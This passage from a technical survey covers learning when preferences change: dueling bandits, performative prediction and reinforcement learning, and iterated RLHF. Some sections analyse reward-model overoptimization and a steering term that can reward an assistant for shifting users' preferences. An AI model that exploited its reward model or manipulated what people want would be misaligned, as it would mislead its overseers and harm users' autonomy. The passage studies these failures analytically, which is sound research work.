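where Δ is the smallest margin above one half by which a current winner beats another arm. For ten arms, two segments and Δ = 0.38, this is about 40,000 out of a million rounds. For 10,000 rounds the bound is larger than 10,000, so it is uninformative. The algorithm does not need to know M or T, but its targets depend on Δ, which a developer would have to guess.

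Their method for strong regret explicitly tests for changes in preferences. It runs any algorithm designed for constant preferences and regularly sets aside some rounds to compare every pair of arms. For each pair it keeps a window of recent results, and if the numbers of wins in the two halves of the window differ by more than a threshold, it restarts the algorithm from scratch. The regret from monitoring and late detection is at most of order K · √(MT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

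Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm's weak regret is at least of order √(KMT). This is compatible with the logarithmic bound above because the worst case allows Δ to shrink as T grows. If M stays fixed, the average regret per round still falls to zero. If preferences change at a constant rate, so that M is proportional to T, the lower bound is also proportional to T.

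Gradual change leads to a similar result. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) describes an earlier algorithm by Saha and Gupta with regret of order V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where V is the total change in the win probabilities. As with the variation budget in NS-DPO, the developer must know V in advance. If preferences drift at a constant rate, the bound grows in proportion to T.

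### Significant shifts and an impossibility result

Counting every change can be too pessimistic. If Alice's preferences keep changing only among dishes she would never order, the assistant has no reason to start again. Suk and Agarwal count only significant shifts. An arm has significant regret over an interval of n rounds if its total shortfall against the current winners is at least √(K · n). A significant shift occurs when every arm has had significant regret over some interval since the last significant shift. As long as at least one arm has not, that arm is "safe" and no new significant shift has occurred, even if the winner changes every day.

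Ideally, an algorithm would achieve dynamic regret of order √(K · L · T) without knowing L, the number of significant shifts (or 1 if there are none). Such algorithms exist for ordinary bandits, where the learner sees a numerical reward. Suk and Agarwal prove that no algorithm can achieve this for dueling bandits if the only assumption is that each round has a Condorcet winner.

Their construction uses three arms, which could be salad, pasta and burgers. Each day, a fair coin decides whether it is a salad day or a burger day for Alice:

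| Comparison | On salad days | On burger days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad beats pasta | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.5 |
| Pasta beats burgers | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.5 |
| Salad beats burgers | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Pasta is safe because it is never more than 0.001 behind the day's favourite. Over 10,000 days, always choosing pasta has a dynamic regret of 10, while always choosing salad has a dynamic regret of about 2,500 because salad always loses to burgers on burger days.

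But the assistant makes only one comparison a day, and every comparison has 50-50 odds. A second version of Alice, for whom salad is the safe choice, would give answers with the same probabilities. The assistant cannot tell the two versions apart, so its regret is at least T/8, or 1,250 here, for at least one of them. The ideal bound with no significant shifts would be of order √(3 × 10,000) ≈ 173. The result depends on the limit of one comparison per day. If the assistant could ask Alice to choose between salad and burgers before serving her lunch that day, it would know which kind of day it was.

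The impossibility disappears if the preferences in each round satisfy two further conditions. Let δ(i, j) be the probability that i beats j, minus one half. There must be a ranking of the arms such that, whenever i ranks above j and j above k:

- δ(i, k) is at least as large as both δ(i, j) and δ(j, k) (strong stochastic transitivity)
- δ(i, k) is at most δ(i, j) + δ(j, k) (the stochastic triangle inequality).

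The lunch example satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but not the triangle inequality, because salad's margin over burgers on a salad day is 0.5 and the two smaller margins add up to only 0.002. Suk and Agarwal give another example that satisfies the triangle inequality but not strong stochastic transitivity, and it rules out the ideal bound in the same way. When both conditions hold, their algorithm achieves the ideal bound, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the number of significant shifts, even if the ranking changes in every round.

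Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy both conditions. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.95, the margins are 0.38, 0.23 and 0.45, and 0.45 lies between 0.38 and 0.61. So a learner can track significant shifts as long as Alice's choices each day follow some set of Bradley-Terry scores, even if those scores change from day to day.

A general preference oracle does not provide this assurance. When preferences are constant and there is a Condorcet winner, the best possible regret is of order √(KT) whether or not the two conditions hold. Giving up transitivity, as game-based methods do, can therefore seem to have little effect on regret while the oracle is fixed, but it makes the best possible regret substantially worse once preferences change.

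These results are still far from applying to language models. The bounds grow with the number of arms, and a language model has so many possible responses that nobody will ever compare most of them twice. Both papers also let the win probabilities depend only on time. Modeling an assistant that gradually won Alice over to burgers would require probabilities that depend on what it had served her.

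## Performative prediction: models that change their own data

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a customer will default may charge them a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues built a general theory of such predictions, in which the data depend on the model in use.

In this theory, θ stands for the parameters of the deployed model. For a reward model, these are the developer's estimate of what people want, and what people want may in turn depend on them. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the data distribution D(θ) that follows from deploying it. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on data point z, its performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

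PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

A model θ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it brings about. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ), the data that θ brought about. Retraining a stable model on those data gives the same model again.

### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on a feature X and on the prediction. To apply it to Alice, let X be 1 when her assistant suggests a burger and −1 when it suggests a salad, and let Y be 1 if she accepts. The model predicts that she accepts with probability 1/2 + θX, but the true probability is

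1/2 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is her own leaning towards burgers, and ε measures how much the prediction influences her, perhaps because the assistant praises the meals it predicts she will accept. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and the loss is squared error.

If predictions had no effect on her, ordinary learning would give θ = μ = 0.20. With that effect, the best fit to data collected under θ is μ + εθ. A developer who starts from θ = 0 and keeps retraining gets 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. The stable point solves θ = μ + εθ, so it is μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

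The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.33.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance that she accepts a burger | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions are correct. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, but its error is lower because the exaggeration makes Alice more predictable. Performative risk measures only the model's error, so a low value doesn't mean the influence was good for her.

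### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point under three premises:

- The loss is smooth. Moving a data point or the model by some distance changes the gradient of the loss by at most L times that distance.
- The loss is strongly convex. Its gradient rises at a rate of at least m as θ moves away from the minimum.
- The data respond weakly to the model. Changing θ by some distance moves the data distribution by at most ε times that distance, and ε is less than m/L. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that data points have to move to turn one into the other.

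The proof bounds how far apart two models can be after one round of retraining. If the models differ by 1, their data differ by at most ε, so the gradients of the average loss on the two datasets differ by at most εL. Because each gradient rises at a rate of at least m, the two minimizers, which are the retrained models, differ by at most εL/m. If εL/m is below one, each round brings the models closer together, and every starting point leads to the same stable point. If it is above one, retraining can move the models further apart.

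In the coin example, L and m are both 2, so the product is 0.2. Three rounds then remove more than 99 percent of the initial distance from the stable point. With a product of 0.9, the same reduction could take 44 rounds.

Retraining can cycle when people respond abruptly. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 0.5, and otherwise crowd onto it. A forecast of 0 causes a jam, so the retrained model forecasts 1. The road is then clear, and the next model forecasts 0 again. No forecast is stable. If the loss isn't strongly convex, retraining can cycle even when people respond smoothly and very weakly. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with a linear loss in which the model alternates between 1 and −1 for any ε above zero.

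Retraining can also diverge. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a video platform that displays videos more prominently when it predicts longer watch times. Suppose the watch time in minutes is 2 plus 1.5 times the prediction. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives 2, 5, 9.5, 16.25 and so on, growing without limit.

Hardt's remedy is to penalize large predictions. Adding λ times the squared prediction to a squared-error loss divides each new prediction by 1 + λ. With λ = 1, the predictions start at 1, 1.75 and 2.31, and converge to 4. The actual watch time is then 8 minutes, twice the prediction. But if every video has the same feedback strength, the predictions converge to values proportional to the part of the watch time that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls the stable signal. The platform can therefore still rank the videos correctly.

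This ranking can fail if the strength of the feedback varies between videos. With the same penalty, a video with a stable signal of 2 and no feedback settles at a prediction of 1, while one with a signal of 1 and feedback of 1.5 settles at 2. The platform would rank the second video higher because its audience is easier to influence.

### Stable points that are far from optimal

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2Kε/m of every optimal point, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can be too loose to be informative.

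In their example, the data consist of a single number, z = εθ, and the loss is −Lθz + mθ²/2. Suppose L and m are 1, ε is 0.75, and θ can be anything from −10 to 10. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so it converges to 0, the only stable point. The performative risk is

(m/2 − εL)θ² = −0.25θ².

This risk is highest at 0 and falls to −25 at either end of the range, so retraining converges to the worst possible model. If θ could range from −100 to 100, the stable model's risk would exceed the optimum's by 2,500. With the original range, K is 10 and the bound on the distance is 15, but every allowed model is within 10 of 0.

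The example satisfies all the premises of the convergence theorem, since εL/m is 0.75. Miller and colleagues find that if εL/m is at most 1/2, and data from intermediate models satisfy a further condition, the performative risk is convex, so standard optimization methods can find its minimum. Between 1/2 and 1, retraining still converges, but possibly to a maximum of the performative risk.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can have the highest possible performative risk even when its predictions are multicalibrated, meaning they match the average outcomes in many overlapping groups.

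To find the optimum, a developer has to anticipate how deploying a model will change the data. Miller and colleagues propose deploying several models to estimate the distribution map, then minimizing the performative risk calculated from that estimate. In the coin example, data from two different values of θ would be enough to estimate μ and ε and calculate the optimum of 0.33.

### The distribution map as a new fixed quantity

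The fixed-reward models in earlier sections treat θ* as constant. Performative prediction lets people's choices change with every deployment, but it applies the stationarity assumption to the map D, the rule by which their preferences respond to a model. In the coin example, this means that μ and ε are constants.

This assumption makes it possible to measure a model's influence. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough when the response has the same linear form as in the coin example. If the models are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, the last change is 0.008 and the one before it is 0.04, so ε = 0.008/0.04 = 0.2. The developer can then calculate μ = 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2 and go straight to the stable point.

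Suppose that Alice's own leaning rises to 0.3 before the last round, for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The third model is then 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.348, and the same calculation gives ε = 2.7. The developer would conclude that the assistant sways her more than 13 times as strongly as it does. Hardt notes that the method fails without restrictions on how the signal and the feedback change over time. Randomly assigning users to different models at the same time would separate the assistant's influence from drift, because each group would experience the same drift.

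Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, allow for some drift. In round t, the data come from

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − wₜ) · D(θ) + wₜ · Pₜ,

where Pₜ is a distribution that changes for outside reasons and wₜ is its weight. The stable point now moves. For a strongly convex loss, retraining can follow it if (1 − w)εL/m is below one, where w is the smallest of the weights. Outside influences therefore make the feedback easier to control. Lee and Zrnic bound the total regret relative to the moving stable point by a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance that the stable point travels. This second quantity plays the same role as the variation budget in NS-DPO.

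If μ in the coin example rose by 0.01 a round, the stable point would rise by 0.0125 a round. Retraining would settle about 0.016 behind it, so the regret would keep growing while the drift lasted.

Lee and Zrnic also ran simulations based on credit data from 30,000 people. When the outside distribution changed at random every round, retraining had lower regret if that distribution's weight shrank quickly. When the outside distribution stayed the same, a large weight was better. D was fixed in both cases, so the simulations did not cover people who become easier or harder to influence over time.

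### When past models still matter

A map from the current model to the data cannot describe people who gradually get used to an assistant, as Kirk and colleagues' participants did. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the model:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

The effects of old models can then fade slowly. In one version, a fixed share of the population responds to the new model each round while the rest stays as it was. In another, some groups respond to the current model and others to models from several rounds ago, perhaps because they hear about changes later.

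Convergence is harder to guarantee when the data distribution has memory. If ε limits the response to both the model and the previous distribution, Brown and colleagues' theorem requires ε(1 + L/m) < 1, whereas the original theorem requires εL/m < 1. When L = m, ε must be below 1/2 rather than below 1.

They show that this stricter limit is necessary. In their example, the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ is the model's prediction. Each retraining sets θ to the previous outcome, so each new prediction is 1 plus 2ε times the last one. With ε = 0.6, predictions that start at 1 go to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing. Without the εd term, they would converge to 2.5.

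A developer could also keep the same model deployed until people's behaviour settles and then retrain. Brown and colleagues prove that this converges too, although their bound on the number of rounds is larger. They define the optimal model as the one with the lowest loss once behaviour has settled. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, compares choosing a model this way to choosing a single action in reinforcement learning, because the definition covers only one model deployed indefinitely.

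The transition function Tr is again fixed. It can represent a user whose tastes depend on every assistant she has used, but she must respond to the same history in the same way every time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to check in practice whether such a function exists, and suggest reading their guarantees as conditional on its existence.

### Stability by mixing models

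*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the assumption that people respond only weakly to the model by letting the developer randomize. The developer uses a mixture, which picks a model at random for each use, and people respond to the model picked. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the resulting data.

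They prove that any no-regret algorithm produces a nearly stable mixture, however people respond. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, whatever the data. After T rounds, the developer mixes all T models in equal shares. The mixture's average disadvantage against any fixed model has two parts, chance in which data points were drawn and the algorithm's regret divided by T. The first part averages zero by a martingale argument like those in earlier sections.

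In the traffic example, retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest, is a no-regret algorithm. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on toward 0.5, and a jam occurs every other round. The mixture's average squared error approaches 0.25, and no fixed forecast can do better on data that are half jams. For this loss, Farina and Perdomo's bound on the remaining gap after T rounds is (1 + log T)/T, which is 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. The mixture also approaches the lowest possible performative risk, although a forecast of 0.5 is of little use to a driver.

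Deploying hundreds of models is often impractical. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a large social media platform that collects plenty of data every day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. The paper's algorithm uses the average gradient from each deployment to cut away part of the remaining parameter space, then calculates how to weight the models it has tried. For d parameters and a stability gap of η, it needs about d · log(1/η) deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. With d = 10 and η = 0.001, that is about 70, whereas the earlier method needs on the order of 1,000 for a strongly convex loss and a million for other convex losses. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no algorithm can do much better when η is at most 1/d.

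If the original premises hold and εL/m is at most one, averaging the parameters of this algorithm's mixture gives a single stable model. When εL/m is clearly above one, finding such a model is PPAD-hard, which is strong evidence that no efficient general method exists.

These results still require the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, which it is not for neural networks. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which every mixture has a stability gap of at least 1/4. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this requirement by assuming that the data respond smoothly to the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as squared error is. But the theorem again requires the data to respond weakly, and for a typical neural network it ensures only that retraining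 gets close to a stable model.

Farina and Perdomo's first paper also covers data that depend in any way on time and all past deployments. It proves that a no-regret algorithm then produces a stable sequence of models, whose average loss is close to that of the best fixed model on the same data. This result assumes no fixed reward, distribution map or transition function, but the guarantee is correspondingly weak. The assistant that pooled all of Alice's answers meets this standard, even though it kept making the wrong choice after her preference reversed. The comparison also holds the data fixed, so it ignores what Alice would have come to want with a different assistant.

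Even this form of stability is not always achievable for policies that act over many steps. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) constructs a case in which every mixture of policies falls short of it by at least a fixed amount.

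## Rewards that depend on the policy

A chatbot or recommender system does more than predict what its users will do. It acts on them, often over many steps, and can change both what they want and what happens next. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended performative prediction to this case. They replace the single Markov decision process with one for each policy,

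M(π) = (S, A, P_π, r_π, ρ).

The transition probabilities P_π and the reward function r_π depend on the deployed policy π, while the states S, the actions A and the starting-state distribution ρ stay the same. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) gives chatbots and recommender systems as the standard example, because their policies affect users' preferences.

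A stable policy is the best one for the environment it brings about, and an optimal policy does best when each policy is judged in its own environment. The two can differ even with a single state. In an example adapted from Mandal and colleagues, an assistant serves a salad with probability q and a burger otherwise. A salad is worth 0.5 − 0.2q and a burger 0.5 + 0.2q, perhaps because an occasional salad makes burgers more enjoyable. If the assistant serves only burgers, both meals are worth 0.5, so it has no reason to change and the policy is stable. But serving a salad a quarter of the time raises the value of a burger to 0.55 and the average value of a meal to 0.525. A developer who retrained on data from this better policy would find burgers worth more than salads and go back to serving only burgers.

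### Regularized retraining

Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. The expected return is then the sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a). In round t, the developer deploys a policy, observes the rewards rₜ and transitions Pₜ that result, and finds the next policy by maximizing

Σ d(s, a) · rₜ(s, a) − (λ/2) · Σ d(s, a)²

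over all the occupancy measures that are possible under Pₜ. The second term favours policies that spread their visits evenly.

The convergence theorem assumes that changing d by some distance changes the rewards by at most ε_r times that distance, and the transitions by at most ε_p times it. Retraining then converges to a stable policy for the regularized problem if

λ > 12 · |S|^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5|S|ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

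where |S| is the number of states. The earlier proof for performative prediction does not carry over directly, because a change in the transitions also changes which occupancy measures are possible. Mandal and colleagues therefore apply a similar argument to the dual problem, an equivalent optimization problem without this difficulty.

The condition can require a very strong penalty. With one state, ε_r = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, λ must exceed 2,400. At that strength, if one of two actions earns 1 and the other earns 0, the policy picks the better action only 50.002 percent of the time. With γ = 0, as in the usual one-step description of RLHF, λ needs to exceed only 0.24, and the policy can always pick the better action. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may also converge with a weaker penalty.

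Later work extends this approach to more realistic data. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy, as Brown and colleagues did for predictions. Pollatos and colleagues allow an adversary to corrupt a share of the training data, and their error bound grows with the square root of that share.

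### Aiming for the optimal policy

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that all of this work aims for stable policies, and propose a method for reaching an optimal one. They add a bonus for randomness, weighted by λ, to the return. Their main theorem gives a condition under which a policy is optimal if no small change would improve it, taking into account how the change affects the rewards and transitions.

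Data from a single policy cannot reveal this effect, so the method compares the returns of pairs of slightly different policies, each in its own environment, to estimate the best direction of change. It then moves part of the way in that direction, while keeping the probability of every action above a minimum. The number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the desired accuracy.

The theorem assumes that the rewards and transitions respond to the policy by a limited amount, that the rate of response changes smoothly, and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability. It also requires λ to be large enough to outweigh the environment's response. People who suddenly lose patience with an assistant would violate the first two assumptions.

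### Stable mixtures of policies

Mandal drops the smoothness assumptions by letting the developer pick a policy at random from a mixture, as Farina and Perdomo did for predictions. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would do better on average in the environments the mixture produces. Local stability is weaker and rules out only first-order improvements. For a single policy, local stability means that no small change would help if the environment stayed the same.

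The Hedge algorithm produces a nearly locally stable mixture however the environment responds. After each deployment, it raises the probabilities of actions that proved more valuable. The remaining gap from local stability shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds.

The case mentioned in the previous section, where no mixture is globally stable, is a chain of stages. At each stage one of two actions is safe, and the other ends the episode with some probability, say 0.2. The safe action is the same at every stage, and it is whichever one leaves the deployed policy worse off. Suppose there are ten stages and the developer mixes policies that choose almost evenly between the actions, so that each action is the safe one half the time. These policies reach the end with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and changing the choice at one stage does not help. But a policy that always took the first action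 would reach the end with certainty when that action is safe and with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 when it is not, for an average of 0.55.

If the transitions always stay within a distance w of some fixed transition probabilities, a version of Hedge reduces the global gap to at most γw/(1 − γ)³ in the long run. With γ = 0.9 and w = 0.01, this bound is 9 out of a maximum return of 10, so it guarantees very little. Mandal also proves that with limited data, no algorithm can always achieve a gap smaller than order γw/(1 − γ).

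None of these results restricts how the rewards respond to the policy. Standard RLHF has no transitions, so the long-run gap is zero, and abrupt changes in preference do not prevent global stability. With |A| possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound after T deployments is √(log|A| / 2T). For responses of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, log|A| is about 2,300, so reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 115,000 deployments. The algorithm also requires the value of every possible response at every deployment. As with predictions, even a globally stable mixture may be far from optimal.

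### The extra term under a KL penalty

The earlier derivation of the KL-regularized optimum held the reward fixed. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) makes this premise explicit. Suppose instead that response y has reward r(y, π). For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y, π) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The probabilities must add up to 1, which a Lagrange multiplier c can enforce. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard optimum in this way. With a reward that depends on π, setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

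r(y, π) + g(y, π) − β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + c = 0, where g(y, π) = Σ π(y′) · ∂r(y′, π)/∂π(y).

The product rule adds the term g, which is zero for a fixed reward. The sum in g runs over every response y′. It measures how giving y slightly more often changes the rewards of all the responses, weighted by how often the policy gives them. Rearranging shows that an optimal policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((r(y, π) + g(y, π))/β).

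The policy now appears on both sides of the equation, so we have to solve for it, and there may be several solutions. Retraining solves the same equation without g.

Suppose an assistant has two responses, A and B, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β is 1. People like A more the more often they get it, so A's reward equals its own probability p. B's reward is always 0. The objective is

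J(p) = p² − p · log(2p) − (1 − p) · log(2(1 − p)).

A developer who measures A's reward under the reference policy gets 0.5. Treating that reward as fixed gives p = σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. But under the new policy A's reward is 0.62, so retraining gives p = σ(0.62) ≈ 0.65, and repeated retraining converges to a policy where p = σ(p). The true optimum instead satisfies p = σ(2p), because g is p for A and 0 for B.

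| Approach | Probability of A | Objective J |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reference policy | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Treat the reward as fixed | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Retrain until stable | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| True optimum | 0.84 | 0.45 |

The optimum is higher because it includes the gain from making A better liked. It isn't stable, because at p = 0.84 A's reward is 0.84, and a developer who treated that reward as fixed would lower p to 0.70 in the next round. The next section discusses whether an assistant should get credit for changing people's preferences.

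The extra term can also lower a response's optimal probability. If people tire of A, so that its reward is 1 − p, treating the reward as fixed gives 0.62 again. Retraining settles at 0.60, but the optimum is 0.50, the same as the reference policy. Both approaches that leave out g give A too often.

In the original example, J has a single peak whenever β is at least 0.5. Chen and Huang's general condition requires β to be at least 4, and the optimum is then only 0.57. Their theorem is therefore far from tight here and applies only when the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference.

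Estimating g requires labels from more than one policy. Suppose a developer knows that A's reward changes linearly with p, and wants to estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.1. With policies that give A 50 and 60 percent of the time, the developer would need about 86,000 comparisons under each. Using policies that give A 10 and 90 percent of the time would reduce this to about 1,400, but would expose people to much more extreme policies.

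### Reward models that change while people stay the same

In the example with A and B, people's preferences changed. When developers repeat the stages of RLHF, the reward model also changes from round to round, but this can happen even if nobody's preferences change. Each new policy produces different responses, so the reward model is trained on different comparisons.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied overoptimization over four rounds of RLHF. Overoptimization happens when a policy exploits errors in the reward model, so that its score keeps rising while the true quality of its responses stalls or falls. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters and used a fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labelers. In each round, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, fitted a much smaller reward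 model to them, and trained the policy on that model.

The small reward model came closer to the fixed one with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, policies that moved very far from their starting point received negative scores from the fixed model. By the fourth round, policies that started afresh each time kept positive scores at similar distances. Two choices worked best:

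- training the reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far
- restarting the policy from the original model in each round, since a policy that had overoptimized rarely recovered.

Keeping all the comparisons makes sense here because the simulated labeler, unlike Alice, never changed its mind.

Wolf and colleagues also describe iterated RLHF as a case of performative prediction. The deployed model is the reward model, with parameters φ, and D(φ) is the distribution of prompts and responses that results from training a policy on that reward model. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem would ensure convergence to a stable reward model if its premises held. Wolf and colleagues doubt the premise that a small change in φ changes D(φ) only slightly, because such a change can greatly alter the policy that PPO produces.

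Their small KL coefficient, β = 0.0001, supports this doubt. If two responses have equal scores and equal probabilities under the reference policy, increasing one score by 0.001 raises that response's optimal log-odds by 10, so its probability goes from 50 to 99.995 percent. A larger β would make the policy less sensitive to small score differences, but would also limit how much it could learn.

### Alignment collapse

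Fresh labels do not always correct a policy that exploits its reward model. Suppose an answer L hundred words long has a true value of L(4 − L), so the best length is 200 words. The reward model can only learn a score proportional to length, φL, and the policy's objective subtracts a length penalty of 0.05L² from that score. After each small change to the policy, the developer retrains the reward model on answers of the current length, which gives φ = 4 − L.

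The reward model is then exactly right for the policy's current answers but wrong for slightly longer ones. Ordinary training treats φ as fixed and lengthens the answers until 4 − L = 0.1L, at about 364 words, where an answer is worth only 1.32. If training had accounted for longer answers lowering φ, it would have stopped at about 190 words, where an answer is worth 3.99 under people's preferences, which stay the same throughout.

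Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this kind of failure as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by retraining. They show that the full gradient of the policy's objective is the gradient that standard RLHF uses plus a steering term. Following the full gradient is equivalent to training on the effective reward

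r̃(x, y) = r_φ(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y).

The influence function I(x, y) describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if response y had slightly more weight in the model's training data. The vector ḡ describes how such shifts would change the average score of the policy's responses. The second part of r̃ is the extra term g from the previous derivation, applied to a reward that depends on the policy through retraining.

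In this setting, where preferences are fixed, the steering term usually corrects for the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates a response, retraining on that response will lower its score, so a policy that anticipates the retraining has less incentive to give it. In the example with A and B, the same term raised the probability of A from 0.66 to 0.84, because giving A more often made people like it more. The term can therefore encourage a policy to change people's preferences when those preferences aren't fixed.

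The correction has limits even with fixed preferences. The game's objective is the retrained model's score, which may differ from the true value. The derivation also requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues checked this condition in a simulation with a small neural network, and it failed at all 81 points they tested.

In the same simulation, standard RLHF drifted away from the best response. A larger reward model largely prevented this, and keeping all the old training data also helped a lot.

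Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, for 500 rounds with one prompt in each. In every round the policy wrote eight candidate responses, and the program trained it on the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the same language model supplied the preference labels. The researchers tested two approximations of the steering term:

- The "relaxed" version compares the reward model's predictions with the frozen model's preferences for each candidate.
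- The "lookahead" version estimates the reward model's errors from how its predictions changed in the latest update, so it doesn't need those preferences when choosing a response.

Another language model then judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
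| Relaxed against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result better indicates what a developer could achieve, and it is modest. Some of the relaxed version's advantage may come from using the labeler's preferences for all eight candidates, whereas standard RLHF uses a label only for the response it selects. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was about 49 percent for all three policies, so the correction did not noticeably harm general ability.

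A developer whose reward model keeps changing could find out why by asking people to compare the same pairs of responses in every round. If their answers stay the same, the change comes from the training data. If their answers change, randomly assigning users to different policies would show whether the policy caused the change.

### When preferences themselves move

Very little theory covers policies that change what people want. Performative reinforcement learning can model such changes in principle, since r_π can represent people's own preferences, but its methods assume that the developer can observe the new rewards after each deployment. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Gauthier and colleagues used a frozen model in place of the human, so the preferences could not change.

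In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) list four earlier studies of models that train on outputs selected by users. All four keep preferences fixed, although one lets them differ between people. In their own setup, users choose among several outputs by the Boltzmann rule, and the next version of the model trains on the chosen ones. Users' preferences then move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

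If the model trains only on chosen outputs, a small initial advantage can grow until one output replaces all the others. Suppose an assistant suggests salads 55 percent of the time and burgers 45 percent, and Alice is indifferent at first. She chooses between two suggestions at a time, and her preference moves halfway towards the assistant's average suggestion each round. If salads and burgers have features of 1 and −1, and the Boltzmann coefficient is 1, the assistant suggests salads 71 percent of the time after six rounds and 96 percent after ten. If her preference were fixed, the share of salads would have stayed at 55 percent.

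Wei and colleagues prove that adding enough data from a fixed reference distribution in every round prevents this lock-in, and that the model and the preferences then converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point. The proof uses a bound on how much one round can amplify a difference between two models. With a Boltzmann coefficient of 1, this bound is about 139, so the proof applies only if chosen outputs make up less than 1/139 of the training data, or about 0.7 percent. A smaller share of reference data may work in practice.

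A KL penalty can play a similar role in RLHF. Suppose the reward for A equals the policy's probability of giving A, the same holds for B, and the reference policy is again half-and-half. If the policy starts by giving A 51 percent of the time, retraining raises that share to about 98 percent with β = 0.25 but returns it to 50 percent with β = 1.

These results depend on the assumption that people come to prefer what they see more of. But Kirk and colleagues' participants rated the warm versions of the models as less engaging over repeated conversations. A developer would have to measure the direction of the effect, as well as its size, before using a model of preference change to predict where retraining will lead.

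## What a fixed-reward objective pursues when preferences change

Even a developer who could predict exactly how an assistant changes people would still have to decide which of those people's preferences to use when scoring it. Carroll and colleagues study this choice with a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). The model has a set Θ of reward parameters and a reward function R_θ for each θ in Θ. The system's actions can change θ, as in the earlier example where the assistant praised burgers.

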